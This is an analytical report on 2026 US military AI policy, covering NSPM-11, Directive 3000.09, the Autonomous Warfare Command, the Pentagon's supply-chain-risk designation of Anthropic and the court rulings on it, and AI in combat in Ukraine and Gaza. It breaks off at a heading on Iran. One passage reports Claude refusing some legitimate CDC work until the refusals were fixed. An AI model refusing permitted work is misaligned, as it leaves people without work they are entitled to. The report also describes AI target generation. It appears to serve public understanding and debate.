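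Trump rescinded, with immediate effect, National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in 2024, and the guidance attached to it. That guidance listed forbidden uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Repealing it did not authorise those uses, because other policies still apply and Congress had declared in a 2024 law that AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons. But the repeal removed a written prohibition three months before the policy replacing the guidance was due.

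The rest of the memorandum mainly sets deadlines. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to complete four tasks. The Pentagon was to update Directive 3000.09, and the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems. Officials were also to produce a classified annex and a plan for computing power that would include secure data centres and a test range for AI.

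Seven more tasks were due after 120 days, on 3 October. Agencies were to revise their procurement so they could quickly bring in the newest models from several vendors, and to set up shared exchanges for data and models. They were to work with companies to protect advanced AI, including against "distillation", in which someone trains a copy on another model's answers. They also had to start a reserve of outside experts, introduce a training curriculum, write a joint strategy on AI risk and submit standard testing methods.

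It is unclear whether agencies met any of these deadlines apart from the one for Directive 3000.09, which is discussed below. Some are hard for outsiders to check because the annex is classified and White House officials review the risk strategy and testing methods before publication. The addition of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil in August fits the policy of buying from several vendors. But OpenAI's product had been on its way since February, and the task was to change the buying process, so the additions are weak evidence that the task was completed.

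Under the policy's deadlines, agencies had to speed up their purchases by the same date that testers only had to submit their methods for approval. If both groups had met that deadline, new models would have begun to arrive faster before the common tests were in use, although individual programmes still have to test what they buy.

NSPM-11 contains no limit on development and no request that companies slow their training of frontier models or meet safety conditions first. Several of its tasks would help companies build and protect such models. But it also prioritises research on making AI more reliable and controllable, which could help anyone who later wants to impose conditions. The memorandum therefore affects restraint mostly through limits on use, the most important of which is the directive.

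### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon appears to have missed the 3 September deadline. It had not released a revised directive by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* and RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. There was still no public sign of one in early December, so the revision's contents are not publicly known.

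The Pentagon is more likely to be late with the update that NSPM-11 ordered than to have issued it quietly. It cleared the directive's 2023 text for public release, and Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, briefed reporters on it because he wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to share an understanding of the policy, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A law from the same year also requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress would soon learn of a secret revision. A quiet update is still conceivable, because NSPM-11 told the secretary to "issue" an update but did not tell him to publish it, and in April the Pentagon approved new, unclassified targeting doctrine without releasing it.

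Trump's instructions for revising the directive could lead to quite different texts. He asked for an update that keeps pace with AI, respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fits the four pillars. Officials could stress adoption and widen the exemptions from senior review, or stress assurance and add tests for weapons that learn or receive frequent updates. Just Security and CSIS have both proposed clearer definitions, and either set could make the directive stricter in some cases.

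The directive bans no weapon, but a looser version could still shorten or remove the two senior reviews, extend the exemptions, or weaken the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weakening that requirement would matter most, because the review process exists largely to apply it.

Other evidence suggests that the administration leans towards looser rules. At talks in Geneva that ended on 4 September, the day after the directive was due, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI from a draft UN text. They also deleted the words "predictable" and "reliable". The deletion of "reliable" is odd, since NSPM-11 requires America's own systems to be reliable. A plausible explanation is that the administration will set such standards for itself but does not want other states to hold it to them. If so, the talks are better evidence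 of its attitude to international limits than of what its own directive says.

The April doctrine is a more direct sign because it suggests that the speed of future wars may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. NDTV reports that the document calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The revision also added material on reducing harm to civilians. Doctrine guides commanders but does not bind them as an order would, so Directive 3000.09 still takes precedence.

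The doctrine also makes it harder to claim that mobilisation caused the change. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the change to a process lasting several years, which must have begun well before Hegseth's January memo. If that is right, one of the clearest moves towards autonomy in 2026 came through routine staff work, without any declaration. The declared deadline had produced no visible change in policy three months after it passed.

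Congress may settle part of this by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. Statutory rules would bind the Pentagon more tightly than its own directive does, because neither the secretary nor his waiver board could set them aside. Both houses would still have to pass the same text.

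### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to hundreds of junior officers and enlisted personnel at Quantico, Virginia. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he told them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Despite that headline, the command had not yet been created. He also called it the fastest peacetime change to a military system in modern history, as Voice of America's *Глава Пентагону оголосив про створення командування автономної війни, враховуючи досвід України* reported. The word "peacetime" fits poorly with the January instruction to act as if the country were at war.

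Two changes followed quickly. A memo issued the same day put Project Agincourt, the team planning the command, under the small Pentagon office that now coordinates spending on autonomy. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. National Law Review reports that he also called for a single executive to control purchases of autonomous systems and for more careers in robotics. The Army is to speed up its work to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and equipment for breaching obstacles by fiscal year 2028. These orders apply only within the Army, and Telle could give them without waiting for Congress.

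The other services are also to create component commands, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A component command supplies a service's forces to a joint commander. If all the services create one, the new headquarters will have people to direct even with few drones of its own.

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had already formed a drone task force called Falcon Strike with partners in the region. Voice of America describes one-way attack drones for use in the air, at sea and under water, and reports that Bahrain had joined the task force by the day of Hegseth's speech. A regional commander with equipment and willing allies could evidently organise drone warfare under existing authority, but the Pentagon still lacked a way to buy such equipment and distribute it across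 the whole force.

The planning memo of 30 November concentrated on that problem. By 4 December, the project's leaders were to send guidance to the joint force and tell the services to set up career fields for robotics. In a passage that Vincent quotes, they also wrote that if Congress did not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could then lend the command some of his own purchasing powers, but he could not give it an appropriation that Congress had withheld.

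Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but its purchasing powers would be narrower than Hegseth wants. The House bill has no equivalent. By early December Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had signalled doubts, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the command's prospects in the final bill as weak.

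The November elections made the timetable harder to meet. Democrats won both houses and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January, so a Democratic Senate would probably decide on the appointment. Democrats in Congress already accuse Hegseth of purging officers who disagreed with him. But the idea of a separate drone command had support in the Senate committee before the election, and Democrats may well accept it and attach conditions to its budget or testing.

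Funding was uncertain across the department. Trump insisted that Congress not cut his $1.5 trillion defence request for fiscal year 2027, but Defense Daily reported that reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, no longer appeared viable. The White House was meanwhile seeking exceptions for favoured programmes in the next stopgap funding bill. Such bills normally hold spending near the previous year's level and prevent new programmes from starting. A command set up to buy drones in very large numbers could therefore spend its first months with staff but little money for drones.

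None of the milestones would alter Directive 3000.09. If the new command wanted to make a drone fully autonomous, the drone would still need the senior reviews unless it was exempt. But the command could make these reviews more frequent and more hurried, since its success would depend on how much it fielded.

### France, Britain, the European Union and China

In June 2026 France designated military AI an "essential security interest", which closely matches the wording of Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article allows a member state to set aside EU rules, including those on open tendering, to protect essential security interests connected with arms production or the arms trade. If the designation rests on the article, the armed forces ministry could buy from a French company such as Mistral without inviting bids from the rest of Europe.

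This is a stronger legal step than the American aim of an "AI-first" force, but it is narrow. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exception strictly and expects a government to justify each use, so the label would not protect every contract. It adds no money by itself and does not change the rules on weapons. Outsiders can judge it by how many contracts France awards without competition and whether rival suppliers challenge them.

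A British minister can set up a task force without legislation and close it just as easily, so the new Rapid AI Delivery Task Force is better evidence of the government's attention to AI than of its commitment. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 committed more than £1 billion to a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The task force would have changed something if that system, or others like it, reached units sooner than the Ministry of Defence had planned, but outsiders could tell only if the ministry published the dates.

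The European Union cannot mobilise in the same sense, because it has no armed forces and its treaties bar it from paying for military operations out of the common budget. Its late-2026 plan for defence AI has to work through research grants, shared purchasing and persuasion of member states. The EU also had no rule on military AI to waive, because its AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The plan therefore changes little about limits on use, however it is worded, and its results will depend on how much national governments buy together.

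Official Chinese policy describes a long build-up and does not announce an emergency. The State Council's 2017 AI plan included military-civil fusion. The 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and logistics. The Communist Party's 2022 congress called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. The armed forces are working towards goals for 2027, 2035 and mid-century. China has had a national defence mobilisation law since 2010, but its AI policy does not depend on invoking it.

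China's leaders may feel just as much urgency but have less need for dramatic announcements. An American defence secretary uses deadlines and waivers partly because authority over purchasing is divided among the services, testers, lawyers and Congress. China's leaders can put a priority into a five-year plan and expect ministries and state companies to follow it. They also publish less that outsiders can check. The official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but has no public line for AI.

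### How far the word "wartime" fits

The Second World War shows roughly how large a mobilisation can be. In fiscal year 1944 the United States spent about $79 billion on defence, about 37 per cent of its national output. In recent years the share has been about 3 per cent. If Congress granted all of the $1.5 trillion Trump requested, and output were $32 trillion (a round figure for 2026), the share would rise to about 4.7 per cent. Matching the 1944 share would take nearly $12 trillion a year, about eight times the request.

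AI accounts for only a small part of the US defence budget, probably 1 to 4 per cent based on what the public can see. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, a little over 1 per cent of a defence request of roughly $1 trillion. The $54 billion for autonomous warfare in the 2027 request would be 3.6 per cent of $1.5 trillion, or about 0.17 per cent of national output. These figures overstate AI spending by counting whole drones, but they also leave out office software, much intelligence work and secret programmes.

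The $54 billion request for autonomous warfare is better compared with the Manhattan Project than with an entire war effort, because each is a single weapons programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about 0.4 per cent of US output in its most expensive year. The autonomous warfare request is a little over two-fifths as large, relative to the economy. If Congress funded it in full, it would be a serious effort to advance one kind of weapon, but civilians would barely notice it. Mobilisation in the 1940s was obvious to civilians because the government stopped the production of private cars in 1942 and rationed petrol, meat and sugar.

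The word "mobilisation" fits the changes in procedure better. Interim approvals, ten-day legal reviews and the rule that delay counts as a risk resemble how officials work in wartime. But the Second World War mobilisation went further. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the president exempt departments from ordinary contract laws when this would help the war effort, while Hegseth's board can waive only requirements the Pentagon itself has imposed.

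Congress strengthened some checks on military contracting during the Second World War. Starting in 1941, a Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated waste and bad workmanship in military contracts, and a 1942 law let the government recover excessive profits from suppliers. These checks were more valuable because officials had little time to examine the contracts they were signing. Empty posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division suggest that, in 2026, it has copied the wartime speed more readily than the oversight.

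## How governments treat developers' own limits on military use

A developer can sell a model to the armed forces and still refuse some uses of it. In 2026 the Pentagon responded to one such refusal by labelling the developer, Anthropic, a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could legally do so.

### How a developer can limit use, and how a government can respond

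The simplest limit is a usage policy, a list of things that customers promise not to do with a product. A negotiated contract clause can replace the standard policy and specify the consequences of a breach. Both depend on the customer keeping its word. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy at the Pentagon and could not see how the department used its model, Claude. A government that dislikes such a promise can negotiate it away, buy from another developer or insist on "any lawful use", a term that lets it use a model for any legal purpose regardless of the developer's policy. It could also break the promise, and the developer might never find out.

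Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, though it may also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says Claude had refused to handle government material including threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. A government can ask for a version with fewer refusals, test each version before using it, or retrain an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. The commercial version has monitoring software that can intervene when it detects harmful activity, but in Claude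 Gov this software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

Finally, a company can withdraw its service, but the effect depends on where the software runs. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services, after press reports that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon, because it handed over each model and could not alter or shut down the copy afterwards. It could only decline to supply the next model. Governments can protect themselves against withdrawal by keeping several suppliers, writing a transition period into the contract or, in an extreme case, using compulsory powers.

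### From contract terms to an ultimatum

At first, the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's limits on military use. By January 2026 the company's policy for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and then a contract worth up to $200 million.

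The disagreement began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted itself and its contractors to be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the one on lethal autonomous warfare by citing Anthropic's own testing, which had persuaded the company that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. He defended the one on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

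Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 made the demand a rule for all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, kept exchanging drafts with Amodei while both sides argued their case in public. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

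Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

The war with Iran started the following day. Preparations for it may have made the parties less patient, but the war did not cause the dispute, which was already months old.

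Officials' later actions are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was dangerous. The memo justifying the designation warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here". In April the White House was discussing how the government might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying it. The more charitable explanation, that officials objected to the terms and not to the software, would be coherent, but it is not what the memo argued.

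### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems only if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage them, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which measures he considered.

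The other law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, including anyone who may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. An agency must normally warn the company and hear its reply before acting, but it can act at once if national security is urgently at stake. Challenges under this law go directly to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which is why there are two cases.

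In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had declared that milder measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. Lin found that the government had breached Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no warning or chance to reply, and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "arrogance", and the memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon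 may choose whichever supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". This is the clearest example in the litigation of the war itself counting against a developer's limits, though the order was only temporary.

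The final ruling, on 25 September, went 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but read the statute as depending on what a supplier does, not on its motives. They also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms, not for speaking about AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

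The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The courts did differ on motive, partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and the wider boycott. They also emphasised different facts about Claude: Lin relied on Anthropic's inability to change a model it had already delivered, while Katsas relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. Both descriptions are accurate, so the majority's concern makes most sense for future models. The Pentagon tests models before using them, which would easily catch a blunt refusal but might miss one that appears only in rare situations. The government gave Lin no evidence that its testing was inadequate.

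For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Contractors may still use it in other work, as MeriTalk explained after the courts first disagreed. Civilian agencies may also still use it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the majority's reading could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which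 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though so few cases offer only limited support for a forecast.

### What the Defense Production Act would allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its main compulsory power lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and most of the act's other powers will lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them. The Pentagon uses priority orders routinely, mostly for ordinary military supplies.

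The regulations under the Act leave a company some room to refuse. It can reject an order for something that it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. How far the government could have compelled Anthropic would therefore have depended on what it ordered:

- An order to serve the Pentagon before commercial customers when computing power is short would have been close to the Act's normal use.
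- An order for the existing Claude without the two prohibitions would have been uncertain. The government could say that it was buying the same product, and Anthropic could say that its usage policy was one of its regular terms.
- An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests would have had the weakest basis, because Anthropic's engineers would have had to make a product the company does not sell. Anthropic would probably also have claimed that the order compelled its speech.

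No court has settled these questions for an AI model, because Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never used it. Lin treated the threat as evidence against him, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. A government could believe that a product is essential and its maker unreliable, but it would then normally try to secure the product rather than order every agency to stop using it.

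### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and published parts of the text. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes. It says that OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

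The weapons clause restricts little because Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, which would preserve the clause's limits if the Pentagon later loosened the directive. The company also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has more practical ability to stop a forbidden use than Anthropic had under stricter wording. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

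Less is public about the other two companies. xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses on classified systems, with no known exceptions. According to press reports in April, Google's classified agreement covers any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly includes a statement that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. That statement is weaker than a promise by the government not to use the model for those purposes.

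All three companies therefore accepted the principle that Anthropic rejected. OpenAI and Google still obtained some wording on the same two subjects, so the Pentagon was apparently willing to discuss them as long as the law, not the company, set the final limit.

### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

NSPM-11 made part of the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

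This rule applies to what a supplier is able to do, regardless of intent. It clearly covers a remote off switch and an unannounced update. Anthropic's two prohibitions are less obviously covered, because a promise in a contract does not physically prevent anything, and the memorandum does not mention "any lawful use". Safeguards that a company runs itself, such as those OpenAI described, may be harder to reconcile with the rule than Anthropic's contract terms. An agency could perhaps solve this by approving the safeguards in advance.

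The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This applies even where such a company is only a subcontractor. The White House did not define a pattern or say how many incidents would make one. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing intelligence on threats or urgent operations, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. An agency that wanted a blacklisted company's best model for cyber defence could presumably use such an exception.

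Agencies may end these contracts "for default" or "for convenience". A contractor defaults when it fails to do what it promised, and it may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government pays for work already done. A company that keeps to a contract with agreed limits has not defaulted, so termination for convenience would usually be the safer option. Federal agencies had this power long before NSPM-11, but the memorandum sets out when to use it. Using it is also safer for the government than calling a company an adversary, since even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from it.

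### Who should decide

The case for the government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding, but the public has no similar control over a company's directors. If a supplier can block a lawful operation, unelected people make part of the decision on the use of force. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued after the April order that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Other owners might also use the same power in ways that supporters of Anthropic's limits would dislike. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet.

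Officers also need to know in advance whether a tool will work. It is unclear exactly what a term like "mass surveillance" covers, and somebody has to interpret it, perhaps during an operation. Michael told the California court that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, it was a serious weakness in Anthropic's offer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this kind of uncertainty too little weight.

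One argument for letting developers set limits is that they know their own products. An engine maker can set a maximum temperature without claiming any authority over air force operations. Anthropic knows far less than the Pentagon about combat, but more about how Claude was trained and where it tends to fail. Language models can make mistakes that are hard to foresee, and in an autonomous weapon a mistake may kill people before anyone can correct it. This objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons may be temporary, because a later model could be reliable enough.

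Better models would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because they could more accurately assemble profiles of millions of Americans from data that the government can legally buy. The developer argues that the law has not caught up. Congress seems to be the right body to change the law for everyone, but that does not mean a company has to sell the service while Congress decides.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his description of the exclusions as "high-level usage areas". Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that refuses. Whether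 compulsion is justified probably depends mostly on whether an equivalent product exists. The armed forces lose little from a refusal if one does, but if a single company has the only adequate model, its refusal is close to a veto and the case for compelling it becomes much stronger.

### Whether one company's limit can last

A lone refusal may also change very little, because other developers sell equivalent products. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

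Project Maven is the longest test so far of a developer's own limits on military use. When Google left the project after staff protests in 2018, it also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The Pentagon found other contractors, and Maven kept growing. Google kept both commitments for almost seven years, then dropped them in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. By the end of that year, GenAI.mil had launched with Google's Gemini model.

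Google's limit changed who did the work on Maven but did not stop it. Microsoft's withdrawal in 2025 may have had a similar result, since the Israeli unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which now supply GenAI.mil.

A company's limit could last longer if its product is clearly better than its rivals' or hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating after the designation, so it evidently did not see the alternatives as perfect substitutes. But leads in AI tend to be short, and Hegseth prefers interchangeable suppliers partly to remove this kind of leverage.

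Alternatively, competitors could adopt the same limit. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and outside support was broad. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among those who urged a rehearing. No competitor is known to have refused the Pentagon's terms because of this support.

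The designation also made it more expensive to hold out. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. These are Anthropic's own estimates as a litigant, and the government pointed to reports that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, after Lin had blocked the measures. A smaller company would have found it harder to take that risk, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

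## What AI has done in combat

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues against slow approvals and suppliers' conditions on the assumption that armed forces need AI urgently. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran offer some evidence of how much AI helps in combat, but most of it comes from people with an interest in the answer, such as commanders, drone makers and anonymous officials.

### Drone guidance under jamming in Ukraine

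In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies a small attack drone by hand, watching video from its camera. The radio link tends to fail close to the target, because the drone drops behind trees or hills and because jammers protect the vehicles and trenches below. Terminal guidance software covers this last stretch. The pilot marks a target in the video while the link still works, and the software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. The pilot may then be unable to call off the attack, but a person has still chosen the target. Directive 3000.09 would normally class such a weapon as semi-autonomous.

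Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to a widely cited estimate. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, gave the New York Times roughly that figure in early 2025, for losses on both sides. The estimate comes from one side in the war, and outsiders have no count to check it against. Ukraine's points scheme for filmed strikes may also make drones look somewhat more important than artillery. The figure measures the effect of drones rather than AI, and pilots steered most of those drones by hand until they hit.

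There is less evidence on AI itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attack drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated the same year that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. That implies a success rate of 20 to 40 per cent without autonomous guidance, and so a smaller gain than Bondar reported. Neither figure comes from a controlled trial, and units may save guided drones for the targets that suit them best.

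Bondar also reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Even if each was two to eight times as likely to hit as an ordinary drone, they would have made only about 1 to 4 per cent of the hits. AI can therefore account for very little of the 70 per cent at that time. Its share of hits has presumably grown since, as guidance modules have become cheaper.

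As a non-AI alternative to guidance software, both sides also fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot block the cable, but it limits the drones' range and can snag. Ukrainian drone makers are even more doubtful about software that picks its own targets. Air Force Times quotes one industry estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

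Even so, terminal guidance is probably the best argument from the three wars for adopting military AI quickly. It solves a problem that kills soldiers every day, and an army that waited a year for it would lose many more drones and pilots. But it needs only small, specialised software, so limits on training frontier models would hardly affect it. A pilot can also still choose each target, so an army could accept fairly strict limits on how it uses AI and keep the benefit.

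### Target generation in Gaza

Israel's best-known military AI systems find targets rather than guide weapons to them. Most public knowledge of them comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. In November 2023 the two outlets described the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. In April 2024, relying on interviews with six officers, they described Lavender, which rates people.

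Lavender reportedly takes in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, such as who shares a messaging group with a known militant and who often changes phones. It gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A commander then has to decide how high a score makes a person a suspect. A lower threshold produces more targets and more mistakes, so the number of errors depends on that choice as well as on the software.

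According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed. The officers also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a junior suspect before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was male.

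The army rejected much of this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could lawfully attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. But they mention this only in a footnote, which cites a single newspaper article.

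The army's and the officers' accounts may differ partly because the army described its rules, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war. A rule that requires an independent examination does not necessarily set a minimum time for it. The dispute over whether Lavender is an "AI system" or a "database" matters less, because a database that ranks people by suspicion can influence an analyst in much the same way. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle most of the disagreement, but Israel has not released any.

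There is better evidence that these systems are fast. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, said it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. He is a named source with direct knowledge, but he was also proud of the system. His figures don't show how many of the targets were correct or worth attacking.

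### A thousand targets in Iran

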